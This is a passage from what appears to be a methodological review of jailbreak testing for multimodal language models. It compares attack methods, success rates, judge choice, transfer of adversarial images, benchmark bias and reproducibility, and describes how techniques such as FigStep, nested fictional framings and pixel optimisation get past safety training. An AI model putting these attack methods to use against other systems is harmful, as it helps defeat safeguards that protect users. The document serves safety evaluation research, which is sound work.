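GPTFuzzer, which repeatedly mutates existing jailbreak prompts, used at least 47 times as many tokens as FlipAttack and succeeded on fewer requests. Using more tokens therefore doesn't guarantee a stronger test. A tester with limited compute could try several methods that use few tokens before starting an automated search.

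An attack that uses more tokens per success can still be more useful if it succeeds on more requests. FlipAttack succeeded on 27 requests and X-Teaming on 151. X-Teaming is in a middle group of attacks that each used roughly 1.6 to 3.3 million tokens, so it used about 11,000 to 22,000 per success. FlipAttack used fewer per success, but it failed on most of the requests where X-Teaming succeeded.

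IDEATOR is in the same middle group. With 63 successes, it used between about 25,000 and 52,000 tokens for each.

These figures apply only to GPT-5.2. A search that stops at its first success makes the most calls on a model that resists it, because it uses its full budget on every failed request. GPTFuzzer succeeded on 93.0% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it would probably have needed far fewer calls there. The published totals also don't separate the target's tokens from the helper models' tokens, which may be priced very differently.

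### Measuring variety

A test that finds 100 versions of one weakness tells a developer less than a test that finds 100 different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues tried to measure this variety by turning each successful prompt into a vector, called an embedding, and comparing the directions of the vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The diversity score is the average distance over all pairs:

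diversity = [2 / (n(n − 1))] × sum over all pairs of (1 − cosine similarity)

Here n is the number of successful prompts, and n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs. If three prompts have pairwise similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the diversity score is 0.2.

EvoSynth scored highest on GPT-5.2, with 0.820. X-Teaming scored 0.795, PAIR 0.787 and IDEATOR 0.770. Methods that rewrite every request the same way, including CodeAttack (0.108) and CipherChat (0.055), scored much lower. JOOD, CS-DJ and Rainbow Teaming scored below 0.001, which the paper takes to mean that they generate nearly identical prompts for different requests.

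That reading is doubtful for image attacks. JOOD, which alters pictures so that they look unfamiliar to the model, succeeded on 130 of the 200 requests. If the typed prompts were nearly identical, the requests must have differed in their pictures. The only embedding model the paper names, text-embedding-3-large, accepts only text, so the diversity score seems to leave out the part of the input that varied. In the paper aeroplane example, an attack could pair the sentence "Answer the question in the picture" with 130 quite different pictures and still have a diversity of zero.

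OpenRT gives HADES, an image attack, a diversity score of 0.604 on GPT-5.2, but the attack's success rate on that model was 0.0%, so there were no successful prompts to compare. OpenRT also gives a score to Rainbow Teaming, which had only one success. One prompt makes no pairs, so the formula divides by zero. Neither score can come from the published formula and success rates. The scores may describe all the prompts, a different run or a looser criterion of success. The diversity ranking can't be relied on until the team explains which prompts it used.

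Part of each score also comes from the requests themselves. A question about malware and one about bullying have different embeddings before any attack changes them. A short template that leaves the request visible will keep much of that difference, while a long template or a cipher may hide it. Testers could calculate the diversity of the 200 plain requests as a baseline. They could also compare several successful prompts for the same request to see whether a method finds more than one way to get an answer.

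OpenRT's measure of stealth has a similar limitation. It uses perplexity, which is higher when a prompt's wording is harder for a language model to predict. FlipAttack, which scrambles the order of the text, scored 412.15, and SeqAR, which invents characters for the model to play, scored 4.18. A filter that rejects strange wording might catch FlipAttack and miss SeqAR. When a bland typed sentence accompanies a picture, the sentence's perplexity doesn't measure how suspicious the picture looks.

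### When a crash counts as a refusal

OpenRT runs many attacks in parallel. If one stops with an error, the program logs the error, records the attack as a failure and continues. This keeps one fault from ruining a long run, but it also lowers the success rate. If crashes are unrelated to whether an attack would have worked, the effect is

measured ASR = true ASR × (1 − share of attacks that crash)

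An attack with a true success rate of 60% would score 45% if a quarter of its runs crashed. The program retries failed calls to commercial services, which should prevent some of these losses. Complicated searches are still more likely to crash than templates because they make more calls to more models, so their real lead could be larger than the published one.

Some of the published rates look odd enough to justify checking the error logs. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 83.5% of requests with Mistral Large 3 but on none with Llama 4 Scout, although the related AutoDAN-R succeeded on 80.0% with Llama 4 Scout. ActorAttack showed almost the opposite pattern, succeeding on 79.0% of requests with Llama 4 Scout and 0.5% with Mistral Large 3. Mistral Large 3 is hardly robust in these tests, since Mousetrap and two other methods succeeded on every request. These gaps may be real, or an attack may have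 failed to run properly on one model, and the success rates alone aren't enough to determine which.

Testers should report errors separately, repeat the affected runs, and check what caused each error. A commercial service may return an error because its safety filter blocked the input, which counts as a failed attack. An error caused by a timeout or a broken helper model is not evidence about safety.

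OpenRT's authorship is another reason to want an independent repeat. OpenRT shares seven of EvoSynth's eight authors, four of IDEATOR's and four of Mousetrap's. EvoSynth had the highest average success rate on the ten multimodal models (97.3%), and IDEATOR had the highest among the image attacks. Researchers usually know how to get the best results from their own methods but may run other people's with default settings. The overlap makes bias possible but doesn't show that it occurred. X-Teaming, a multi-agent search from a different team, averaged 84.7%, so the evidence that such searches are strong doesn't come only from EvoSynth.

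### Generated pictures against optimised ones

OpenRT gives no results for gradient searches over pixels, so it can't show how they compare with handwritten image layouts. Weng and colleagues made that comparison in MMJ-Bench (AAAI 2025). They tested three attacks that generate a new picture (FigStep, MM-SafetyBench and HADES) and three that optimise the pixels of a picture (VisualAdv, ImgJP and AttackVLM).

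The six target models were LLaVA 1.5 and 1.6, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP and two sizes of MiniGPT-4. All are open models from before 2025, so the rates are now history. The choice of judge still matters, because it reverses the result:

| Attack | Kind | GPT-4 as judge | HarmBench classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FigStep | Generated | 51.7% | 25.1% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Generated | 39.1% | 22.2% |
| HADES | Generated, with some optimisation | 54.1% | 26.4% |
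| VisualAdv, average of three versions | Optimised | 41.7% | 37.6% |
| ImgJP | Optimised | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| AttackVLM | Optimised | 42.3% | 38.1% |

HADES and FigStep ranked highest when GPT-4 was the judge, but all three optimised attacks beat all three generated ones when the HarmBench classifier was. Weng and colleagues suggest that models often describe the harmful content of a generated picture without answering the request. GPT-4 may count such a description as harmful, while the classifier may not, because the model hasn't done what the attacker asked. The judges disagree much less about the optimised pictures, which don't show the request openly.

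If this explanation is right, the classifier comes closer to measuring whether an attacker gets usable help. Human labels for a sample of replies would show whether it is right, but the paper doesn't include any. Testers who compare the two kinds of attack should at least separate replies that answer the request from replies that only describe the picture.

Success rates also depended on the target model, even when the HarmBench classifier judged every response. FigStep succeeded 42.0% of the time on Qwen-VL and 6.0% on the smaller MiniGPT-4, while ImgJP succeeded 11.0% of the time on Qwen-VL and 51.0% on the same MiniGPT-4. ImgJP did well there partly because the researchers had optimised its pictures on MiniGPT-4 models. This can't fully explain the automated attacks' weak results on Qwen-VL, since AttackVLM queried each target directly and still succeeded on Qwen-VL only 7.5% of the time.

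Weng and colleagues think that models with better image understanding are more vulnerable to generated pictures. Their examples support this. InstructBLIP often just repeated the text in FigStep's image, and MiniGPT-4 apologised for being unable to generate an image, although the prompt hadn't asked for one. FigStep had low success rates on both models even though neither recognised any danger. A gradient search doesn't need the model to read a sentence in the picture, so it can succeed on models that fail this way.

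The defence tests give another reason to use both kinds of attack. AdaShield, which adds a protective instruction to the input, cut FigStep's average success from 25.1% to 0.9%. CIDER, which looks for pictures whose meaning shifts after a program removes noise, cut ImgJP's from 42.1% to 2.7%. Weng and colleagues tested these two defences only on the kind of attack each was designed to stop, so the results don't show whether AdaShield stops optimised pixels or CIDER stops drawn text. A developer who installed only one could still be exposed to the other kind of attack. The other two defences in the study, VLGuard and JailGuard, faced both kinds. VLGuard, which trains the model further on safety examples, stopped every attack on the two LLaVA models, but FigStep still succeeded 33% of the time on Qwen-VL.

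The defences also affected ordinary use. On a general test of image understanding scored from 0 to 1, CIDER lowered LLaVA 1.5's score from 0.31 to 0.19, and AdaShield lowered it to 0.15. But AdaShield raised LLaVA 1.6's score from 0.31 to 0.37, so testers have to measure this effect on each model as well.

### Why handwritten framings still score high in MMJailBench

OpenRT and MMJailBench agree that most simple templates fail against recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In MMJailBench, handwritten framings have average success rates of 2.17% on GPT-5 and 8.96% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the closest relatives of OpenRT's two most resistant models. Wang and colleagues' average across all the models in MMJailBench is 45.64%, which seems to conflict with OpenRT's rates for FigStep and MM-SafetyBench. However, the two studies have no target model in common, and half of MMJailBench's models are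 small open ones, which average 51.6%, compared with 38.5% for the other half.

The templates differ too. FigStep always draws the request as text in an image, while half of MMJailBench's inputs contain typed instructions, which succeed more often. MMJailBench also averages over six framings. Grok 4 Fast complied with 74.15% of inputs that used the structured-document framing and 3.53% of those that used the system-role framing. FigStep's 5.5% on the newer Grok 4.1 Fast is close to the lower figure.

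DeepInception, one of OpenRT's text attacks, also shows how much the template matters. It wraps a request in nested fictional scenes and uses no picture or search, but its success rate averaged 51.9% on the ten multimodal models and exceeded 80% on five of them. The fictional story was also the strongest framing on average in MMJailBench. Handwritten fiction worked on many models in both studies, but in OpenRT it rarely worked on some of the most resistant ones, with success rates of 15.5% on GPT-5.2, 3.5% on Gemini 3 Pro Preview and zero on Claude Haiku 4.5.

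Different criteria for success widen the gap between the two studies' rates. MMJailBench counts scores of 4 and 5 as successes, while OpenRT counts only 5. The scales are also worded differently, so a 4 means actionable harmful help in MMJailBench but a clear violation without full compliance in OpenRT. The judges and requests differ too, and neither paper publishes how many replies received each score. Readers therefore can't convert one study's rates to the other's threshold.

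To find out how much each difference matters, a tester could send MMJailBench's smaller set of 1,500 inputs to the models in OpenRT and have both judges score every reply at both thresholds. The tester could then run FigStep and IDEATOR on the same 272 requests to compare handwritten framings, an older image template and an automated search.

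## Using attacks found on one model to test another

Outsiders who use an open model to attack a closed one rely on transfer, as do benchmark makers who run the same fixed test set on every new model. Researchers use "transfer" to mean three different things.

### Three meanings of transfer

A template transfers if the same wording or layout works on many models when the tester changes only the request in the slot. FigStep transferred fairly well among the open models of 2023 but transfers poorly among recent commercial ones.

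A saved image or prompt transfers, in the strict sense, if a search found it on the source model and it also works on a different target model. The results of a frozen test set depend on this kind of transfer.

A search method transfers if it succeeds when a tester reruns it on a new model, even if it finds completely different inputs each time. IDEATOR transferred in this sense to most of the models in OpenRT.

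A claim that an attack "transfers to ten models" may only mean that the researchers searched for an attack on each of the ten models separately. Readers can check whether the attacker used the target's replies at any stage before the final measurement. If so, the result comes at least partly from a search on the target.

### Optimised images that worked only on their source

The most thorough evidence on saved images comes from Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They tested more than 40 open models, including 18 they built by combining different vision encoders and language models. This let them check whether two models that share a part also share a weakness. The results are now dated, since all the models are from 2024 or earlier.

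Each attack optimised a single image to make harmful answers more likely across a set of requests. The image was then tested on requests not used in the optimisation. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and how useful the answers were, so a model that replied with nonsense did not count as jailbroken.

Researchers first optimised images against one model at a time, using 30 different source models. In fewer than 500 steps, the search always produced an image that jailbroke its source model, but the image had little or no effect on any other model. This held whether or not the two models shared a vision encoder or a language model, and whether or not the language model had safety training. Changing the starting image or the set of requests made no difference either.

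In earlier work on image classifiers, optimising an attack against several models at once had helped it transfer to others. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore optimised images against three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it.

Breaking eight models also took about as many steps as breaking one, which suggests a possible explanation. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that there are so many possible images that a search may find one that breaks each of the eight models separately, without exploiting a weakness they share. A 512-by-512-pixel colour image can take about 10^1,900,000 forms, while a string of 20 text tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can take about 10^104.

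### Transfer between near-identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions that would make transfer easier. They compared models that had started from the same encoder, language model and untrained connector, and differed in one detail of their later training. The figures are approximate ratings of how harmful and useful the answers were, which is not the same as a share of requests:

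| Target model | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The source model itself | 15% to 30% | 87.5% |
| Same start, additional training data | 15% | 40% to 60% |
| The source model after three times as much training | 30% | 40% |
| Same start, connector trained alone first | not stated | no transfer |

Attack images became steadily less effective on later versions of the model they were optimised on. An image optimised after one pass through the training data worked best on versions trained for 1.25 or 1.5 passes, less well after two, and hardly at all after three. The extra training was unrelated to safety, so a saved image can stop working even if the developer has done nothing to block it.

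Larger groups of close relatives gave much better results. Schaeffer and colleagues took nine of these related models, set one aside as the target and optimised an image against the other eight. Ratings on the target came close to the maximum, except when it was the model whose connector had been trained alone first, which still resisted. Schaeffer and colleagues have no mathematical definition of "highly similar", so a tester can't tell in advance which models are close enough. An outsider is also unlikely to have eight close relatives of a closed commercial model.

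The team does not claim that transferable attacks are impossible. It lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches and says that a different search might have given very different results.

At least one earlier paper had reported success. Niu and colleagues, who developed ImgJP, optimised images on three versions of MiniGPT-4 and reported that the images also worked on other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that the scoring may explain the disagreement. Niu and colleagues counted a reply as a success unless it began with a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", so nonsense would count, and they did not report how often the models complied without the attack. Schaeffer and colleagues sent one of the published examples, a request for fake news, to the same version of LLaVA without an image and got nearly the same answer. The success rate that Niu and colleagues reported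 on LLaVA, about 25%, was also close to what Schaeffer and colleagues measured on their own models without an attack.

*Align is not Enough* (2025) claims better transfer than earlier attacks. Its success rates were consistently lower under a stricter measure than under a check for refusal phrases, because some replies contained no such phrase but still failed to carry out the request. The attack also combines an optimised image with an optimised string of text, so its success may not be due to the image alone.

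### Why the images fail elsewhere

Rando and colleagues (2024) independently failed to transfer jailbreak images between versions of Chameleon, a model that processes images and text together from the start. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tried to explain why such images fail to transfer even though attacks on text models and image classifiers often do.

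Their explanation starts with two models that give the same output for every input but represent information differently inside. An attack on the input must therefore affect both models equally. An attack that shifts the internal vectors works on both only if their vectors are aligned. Similarly, moving three centimetres up the page leads to different places on two maps of the same city if one has north at the top and the other has east.

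In the simplest version, the first model's output is w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the internal vector for input x and w is a list of weights. Adding a small vector δ changes the output by w · δ. If the second model stores the same information in rotated form, the same δ changes its output by w · (Qδ), where Q is the rotation. For the δ that does most damage to the first model, the share of the effect that carries over is

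effect on second model / effect on first model = cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and Qw. For a random rotation in H dimensions, the average size of this ratio is about √(2/(πH)). With 4,096 dimensions that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to work against the attacker as for them.

Gupta and colleagues argue that carefully tuned images don't transfer between models, even though they are inputs, because each model's connector translates images into vectors in its own way. They say a tuned image therefore acts like a shift in one model's internal vectors. When they gave the same pictures to several models, no two had similar vectors just after the connector. When they skipped the encoder and connector and optimised the vectors that enter the language model, the attacks transferred. This supports their explanation but doesn't give an attacker a usable image, since users can only upload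 pictures.

Text attacks can transfer between models where image attacks fail, but not reliably. Gupta and colleagues used a version of GCG to find text strings on pairs of multimodal models and tried them on 14 others, without images. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target. The strings seemed to work better when the target's language model was from the same family, while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference.

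The explanation fits models made by joining an encoder to a language model, though real models differ by more than a rotation. Gupta and colleagues did not test models that process images and text together from the start. They suggest that Chameleon's versions also represent images too differently, but have not measured this.

### Do later attacks overturn the 2024 result?

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, report an image that works on unrelated models even though they optimised it against only one, Qwen2-VL 7B. Their attack, UltraBreak, also seems to reword the typed request, since its text had different success rates from the plain request even without the image. The open targets date from 2023 to 2025. On the harmful requests of AdvBench, the rates were:

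| Model | Plain request | UltraBreak's text, no image | Text and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B (source) | 0.4% | 10.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.9% | 10.4% | 71.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 35.8% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 2.1% | 2.1% | 30.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 21.4% | 91.2% | 92.9% |

On LLaVA 1.6, nearly all of the increase came from the text. On GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different developer than the source model, the text added nothing and the saved image added about 28 points, so the image did transfer. But GLM-4.1V's answers were often weak. They averaged 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were, compared with 0.79 for LLaVA 1.6.

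The evidence on commercial models is thinner. Cui and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models from 2025 or earlier, and left out the most harmful requests. UltraBreak raised the average success rate from 20.0% to 32.3%. The percentages suggest about 50 requests per model, so the gain on any one model could be chance, although success rose on all three. Cui and colleagues also found that attacks generally transferred less well to larger models, so these results may not hold for the largest ones.

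Their results confirm part of what Schaeffer and colleagues found, that an image produced by ordinary optimisation works mainly on the model used to create it. When they removed the features meant to make the image work on other models, it succeeded on 63.3% of the AdvBench requests with the source model but only 2.3% with Qwen2.5-VL and 9.4% with GLM-4.1V.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much higher transfer rates for a different goal. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, they altered pictures so that models would describe a different scene. Their attacks succeeded 77.1% of the time on average across ten commercial models, without querying the targets during the search. The rate was 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1.

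These results show that small changes to pixels can carry over to recent closed models. But success here means the model misdescribes a picture, for instance by reporting a market that isn't there, and it can do that without answering a harmful request. The results also fit Gupta and colleagues' explanation that an internal attack should transfer when models represent pictures in similar ways. Nie and colleagues found this similarity in the late layers of different vision encoders in the models they compared.

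*Jailbreak Connectivity* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the most recent claim, reporting that on harmful requests its images beat FigStep by 24.7 percentage points on GPT-5.6 and 27.3 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each new target model, the method trains small classifiers on the model's responses to earlier attack images, then uses them to guide the search for new images. The images are therefore partly fitted to the target, so the test falls between reusing a saved attack and running a new search. The paper also uses all 13 scenarios of MM-SafetyBench, including the advice and politics questions that models often answer without any attack.

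The finding that ordinary optimised images rarely work on models other than their source still holds. But the image from Cui and colleagues jailbroke several unrelated open models, which disproves the broader conclusion that no saved image can do so. For large commercial models, these papers show that saved images can make a model misread their content, and that images partly fitted to a target can get harmful answers. They give little evidence that an image made without any feedback from such a model would get harmful answers from it.

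### Attacks that work through meaning

A picture of a classroom with a question about a craft lesson means the same thing to any model that can understand both. Attacks that rely on this meaning don't depend on how one model's connector translates pixels, so they should transfer more easily between models, and older results suggest that they do.

IDEATOR developed its attacks on MiniGPT-4, where they succeeded on 94% of requests. The same attacks worked 82% of the time on LLaVA, 88% on InstructBLIP and 75% on Chameleon. All of these models date from 2023 or 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the comparison with optimised pixels is still useful. Optimised pixels had failed to transfer even between versions of Chameleon, while IDEATOR's human-readable pictures and questions worked on Chameleon despite being developed on a completely different model.

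A readable attack can still fail on a model with better safety training, as most of VLJailbreakBench's challenge set did on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

*Red Teaming GPT-4V* (2024) compared text and image jailbreaks on GPT-4V and several open models, all of which are now old. It concluded that image methods transferred less well than text methods. Schaeffer and colleagues cite it as separate confirmation that two early image attacks, including the one by Qi and colleagues, transferred poorly.

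### Carrying text jailbreaks over to multimodal models

A multimodal model that contains a language model may inherit its weaknesses. *JailBreakV* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with JailBreakV-28K, a set of 28,000 inputs.

JailBreakV-28K began with 2,000 harmful requests in 16 categories. It used four kinds of text jailbreak, including GCG and 78 handwritten templates from a study of ChatGPT, to produce 89,940 prompts against eight language models. It then sent every prompt to all eight, ranked the prompts by how many models each one broke, and kept the top 5,000. Pairing each prompt with four kinds of image gave 20,000 of the benchmark's 28,000 inputs. The other 8,000 came from FigStep and three versions of the MM-SafetyBench attack.

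Llama Guard judged the replies of ten open multimodal models, all from 2024 or earlier. Averaging the published rates over the ten gives:

| Input | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Text jailbreak with a natural photograph | 54.3% |
| Text jailbreak with random noise | 56.8% |
| Text jailbreak with a blank image | 57.3% |
| Text jailbreak with a generated picture | 57.6% |
| FigStep | 11.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench, generated picture | 6.5% |
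| MM-SafetyBench, drawn text | 14.9% |
| MM-SafetyBench, picture and drawn text | 19.5% |

The text jailbreaks clearly carried over, and the choice of image hardly mattered. Luo and colleagues report an average success rate of 50.5% for these jailbreaks, but the rates for the individual models average 56.5%. Only the higher figure fits the paper's overall rate of 44%.

They also conclude that text attacks are more effective than image attacks. Their test can't establish this, because they selected the text prompts from almost 90,000 candidates based on their success on eight models, but didn't select the images this way. A fair comparison would apply the same selection to both or to neither.

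The same prompts can succeed at different rates on models that share a language model. The selected prompts succeeded 92.7% of the time on Vicuna 7B alone, but averaged about 61% on LLaVA 1.5 and 29% on InstructBLIP, two multimodal models built on it. The additional training, the connector or the way each model handles long prompts could explain the gap, but the published results don't separate these causes.

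Readers should be careful with the results by harm category, because the figures for OmniLMM must be wrong. They are identical to Bunny's in all 16 categories, although the overall rates are 58.1% for OmniLMM and 38.0% for Bunny. None of the 16 exceeds 51.4%, so they cannot average 58.1%.

### How saved attacks distort a ranking

If a tester keeps only the attacks that worked on one model, that model will look unsafe on the resulting test, however safe it is. The attacks' success rate against it would be 100% if it gave the same replies again and the judge reached the same verdicts. In practice the rate is often lower, as it was for GPT-4o Mini in VLJailbreakBench. Even so, GPT-4o Mini ranked as the least safe of the 11 models.

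Cui and colleagues provide a clear example of the problem. They tested UMK, an earlier attack that optimises an image and a string of text together, with Qwen2-VL as the source. They also tested FigStep, which has no source model. On 315 requests from FigStep's question set, the rates were:

| Model | Plain request | FigStep | UMK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 7B (source for UMK) | 18.4% | 44.8% | 97.8% |
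| Qwen-VL-Chat | 22.9% | 69.5% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 14.3% | 54.0% | 15.2% |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 80.3% | 47.9% | 20.6% |
| Kimi-VL | 39.4% | 73.0% | 12.7% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 46.0% | 88.3% | 50.8% |

Qwen2-VL is the safest of the six models under FigStep and by far the least safe under UMK. Qwen-VL-Chat looks almost perfectly safe under UMK, but it answers more than a fifth of the same requests when asked directly. On three of the five other models, UMK succeeded less often than the plain request, so it seems to have disrupted those models' answers instead of jailbreaking the models. The UMK results alone therefore show which model the attackers used, but very little about how safe the models are.

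Models closely related to the source model can also look less safe than unrelated ones, because they are more likely to share the weakness the search found. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this in models that differed in one detail of training. But a shared brand name doesn't reliably indicate a shared weakness. UMK had lower success rates on the two other Qwen models than on GLM-4.1V, and Cui and colleagues note that those two models come from separate training runs.

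A made-up example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose three models are equally safe, and a new search would succeed on 60 of 100 requests with any of them. A tester runs the search on Model A and saves the 60 successful attacks. Half of these also work on Model B, a close relative of A, and a tenth work on Model C, which is unrelated. The measured success rates are therefore 100% for A, 50% for B and 10% for C, even though the true rate is 60% for all three.

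The saved set also leaves out the 40 requests for which the search failed on Model A, so the test will miss any that Model C would readily answer.

### Reducing the bias

Adding more attacks from the same source won't make a test set better at testing other models. Zhang and colleagues took two images that had jailbroken Qwen3-VL 8B, found a curved path between them, and sampled 21 images along it, all of which worked. A tester could therefore fill a frozen test set with thousands of images that all exploit one weakness in one model.

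Using several unrelated source models helps more. Suppose the tester in the example also saves 60 attacks from each of two other models, D and E, which are unrelated to A, B and C and to each other. A tenth of each one's attacks work on any unrelated model. The three ways of testing then compare as follows:

| | Attacks from A only | Attacks from A, D and E | Leaving out attacks from the model itself or a relative | New search on each model |
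|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| Model B, related to A | 50% | 23% | 10% | 60% |
| Model C, unrelated | 10% | 10% | 10% | 60% |

With attacks from three sources, Model A answers all 60 found on it and six from each of the other two sources, or 72 out of 180. The gap between Models A and C shrinks from 90 percentage points to 30. It disappears when the tester scores each model only on attacks from unrelated sources.

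This works here because every source's attacks are equally strong. In a real test, Model D's attacks might transfer better than Model A's, and the subsets used to score different models would then differ in difficulty. A simpler solution is to leave all the source models out of the ranking and score the rest on the same inputs. If only one close relative remains, as Model B would in this example, the tester should leave it out too or report it separately.

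JailBreakV-28K already uses prompts developed on eight language models, and it ranks multimodal models instead of those language models. The selected prompts succeeded on between 38.6% and 92.7% of attempts, depending on the language model, so using a model in the search did not always push its rate close to 100%. But keeping the prompts that broke the most models favours widely shared weaknesses, so the set could miss a serious weakness that only one model has.

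A handwritten template can also have a source model. If its author tried different wordings on one model until something worked, that model is at a disadvantage, just as the source model of an automated attack is. Benchmark makers should say which models they used while writing their templates, even if they wrote them entirely by hand.

None of these changes to a frozen test set recovers the true rate of 60%. In the example, removing the bias from the ranking leaves every model at 10%, because most of the saved attacks don't transfer. To estimate what an attacker could achieve against a particular model, the tester has to rerun the search on it, with the same query budget and helper models for every target. If the saved attacks succeed 10% of the time and the new search 60%, the saved attacks did poorly because most of them didn't transfer. If both rates are low and the search passes its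 control tests, the tester has much better reason to think the model resists that kind of attack.

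## Repeating the measurement later

Suppose a model answers 40% of a benchmark's requests in March and 25% in September. The developer may have made the model safer, but the drop could also come from chance or from a change in the test. A tester can't tell which without knowing how much of the March test was repeated in September.

There are three ways to repeat a measurement. A tester can send the same inputs again, follow the same procedure from the start, or check whether a different test leads to the same conclusion, such as that one model is safer than another. What is possible depends on the kind of test:

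| | Same inputs | Same procedure | How to check the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template set | Yes | Partly: anyone can fill in the templates again, but a second author following the same rules would write different ones | Use templates by another author |
| Saved attack set | Yes | Only while the source and helper models are available | Use attacks from other source models |
| Live search | Only if the tester saves them | Yes, while the helper models are available | Run a different search method |

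Even identical inputs may not give identical results, as Hughes and colleagues found when they sent successful attacks to the same model again.

### What can change between runs

Some of the variation is random. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers collected ten replies to each jailbreak prompt. For nearly one in five prompts, the judge gave one reply the lowest possible score and another the highest. A tester who collects one reply per prompt in March and one in September will therefore see many verdicts change even if the model stays the same. Running part of the test twice on the same day shows how much change to expect from chance.

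Commercial providers can also change a model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) mentions updates to weights, safety policies and the systems that run the model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) also mentions quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely, and edits to the system prompt, the instructions a provider adds to every conversation.

Such changes seem to be common. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), researchers queried 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months to detect shifts in the probabilities of the first word of each reply. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 of the models. All but three of the changes involved open-weight models, although this may partly reflect which services report word probabilities. A tester who needs an open model to stay the same should download the weights instead of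 using a hosted copy.

A change in the model behind a name can reverse a finding. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They had used a general model name, which the provider can redirect to a newer version. A dated name is safer, but *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) raises the possibility that the configuration behind a dated name can also change.

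Announced updates can also make a model less safe. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), an automated attacker got 620 confirmed harmful answers from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1, although it used half as many attack families on the newer model. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested.

Judges and helper models may become unavailable between runs. Replacing a judge sometimes makes little difference. In *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker* (2026), a second model scored the same saved replies to a multimodal attack, and the success rate went from 82.02% to 81.13%. But in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that attacks in rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without refusal keywords counted as a success, and 2.7% when a language model judged the content.

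Testers should therefore save every reply and score the same replies with both the old and new judges before the old one becomes unavailable. An open judge avoids this problem if the tester keeps a copy of its weights. Wang and colleagues built one for MMJailBench, but their main results all use GPT-5 as the judge, so a tester would first need to compare the two judges.

The table lists what to record for each source of change:

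| What can change | Effect on the result | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Random word choice | Replies to the same input vary | Temperature and other settings, number of replies per input, every reply |
| Hosted model | Different behaviour under the same name | Provider, dated model name, time of each call, replies to a fixed set of harmless questions |
| Input filter | A separate program blocks the request before the model sees it | Error messages, and whether the filter or the model refused |
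| Image resizing | Shrinking or compressing an image blurs drawn text or removes small pixel changes | The exact file, its dimensions and format, the version of the software that prepares it |
| Helper models and judges | A replacement writes different attacks or gives different verdicts | Version, full instructions, all outputs |
| Random seed, the starting number for a program's random choices | The search takes a different path | Seed and software versions for each run |

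Fixing the seed doesn't make a whole search repeatable if it uses a hosted model, because the service may still return different text.

### Rebuilding published attacks

To repeat someone else's procedure, a tester needs an accurate description of it. Schaeffer and colleagues found that papers on image jailbreaks sometimes describe their own methods incorrectly, and that only a close reading of the code reveals the errors.

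*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether published attacks can be repeated. The researchers used AI agents to rebuild 30 attacks on text models. One agent turned each paper into a detailed plan, a second wrote the program, and a third checked it against the plan. The agents had the original code for 22 attacks and only the paper for the other eight. The researchers then ran each attack on a model from the original paper, usually GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and matched the original requests, settings and judge as closely as they could.

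The new success rates were on average only 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. But this average hides larger differences that cancel out. The new rate was within 5 points of the published one for 18 attacks and more than 10 points away for six. An attack called ISA fell from 72% to 56%, while SATA-MLM rose from 68% to 88%. Ignoring direction, the published figures give an average difference of 5.9 points. (The paper reports 5.7, but three of the differences it lists don't match the rates beside them.)

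The design also favours a small average difference. If an attack scored more than 10 points below the published rate, the team gave its program an extra round of repairs, but they didn't do this for attacks that scored too high. The extra repairs cut the average shortfall of six programs from 16.2 points to 7.6.

Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks with and without the original code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it. The difference was about 5 points for a simple template and 48.6 points for GTA, a complicated multi-turn attack. Papers often leave out details such as when to retry, and these matter more in a complicated program. Having the original code probably also helps with multimodal attacks, which need additional instructions for making and processing images, but Fang and colleagues didn't test any.

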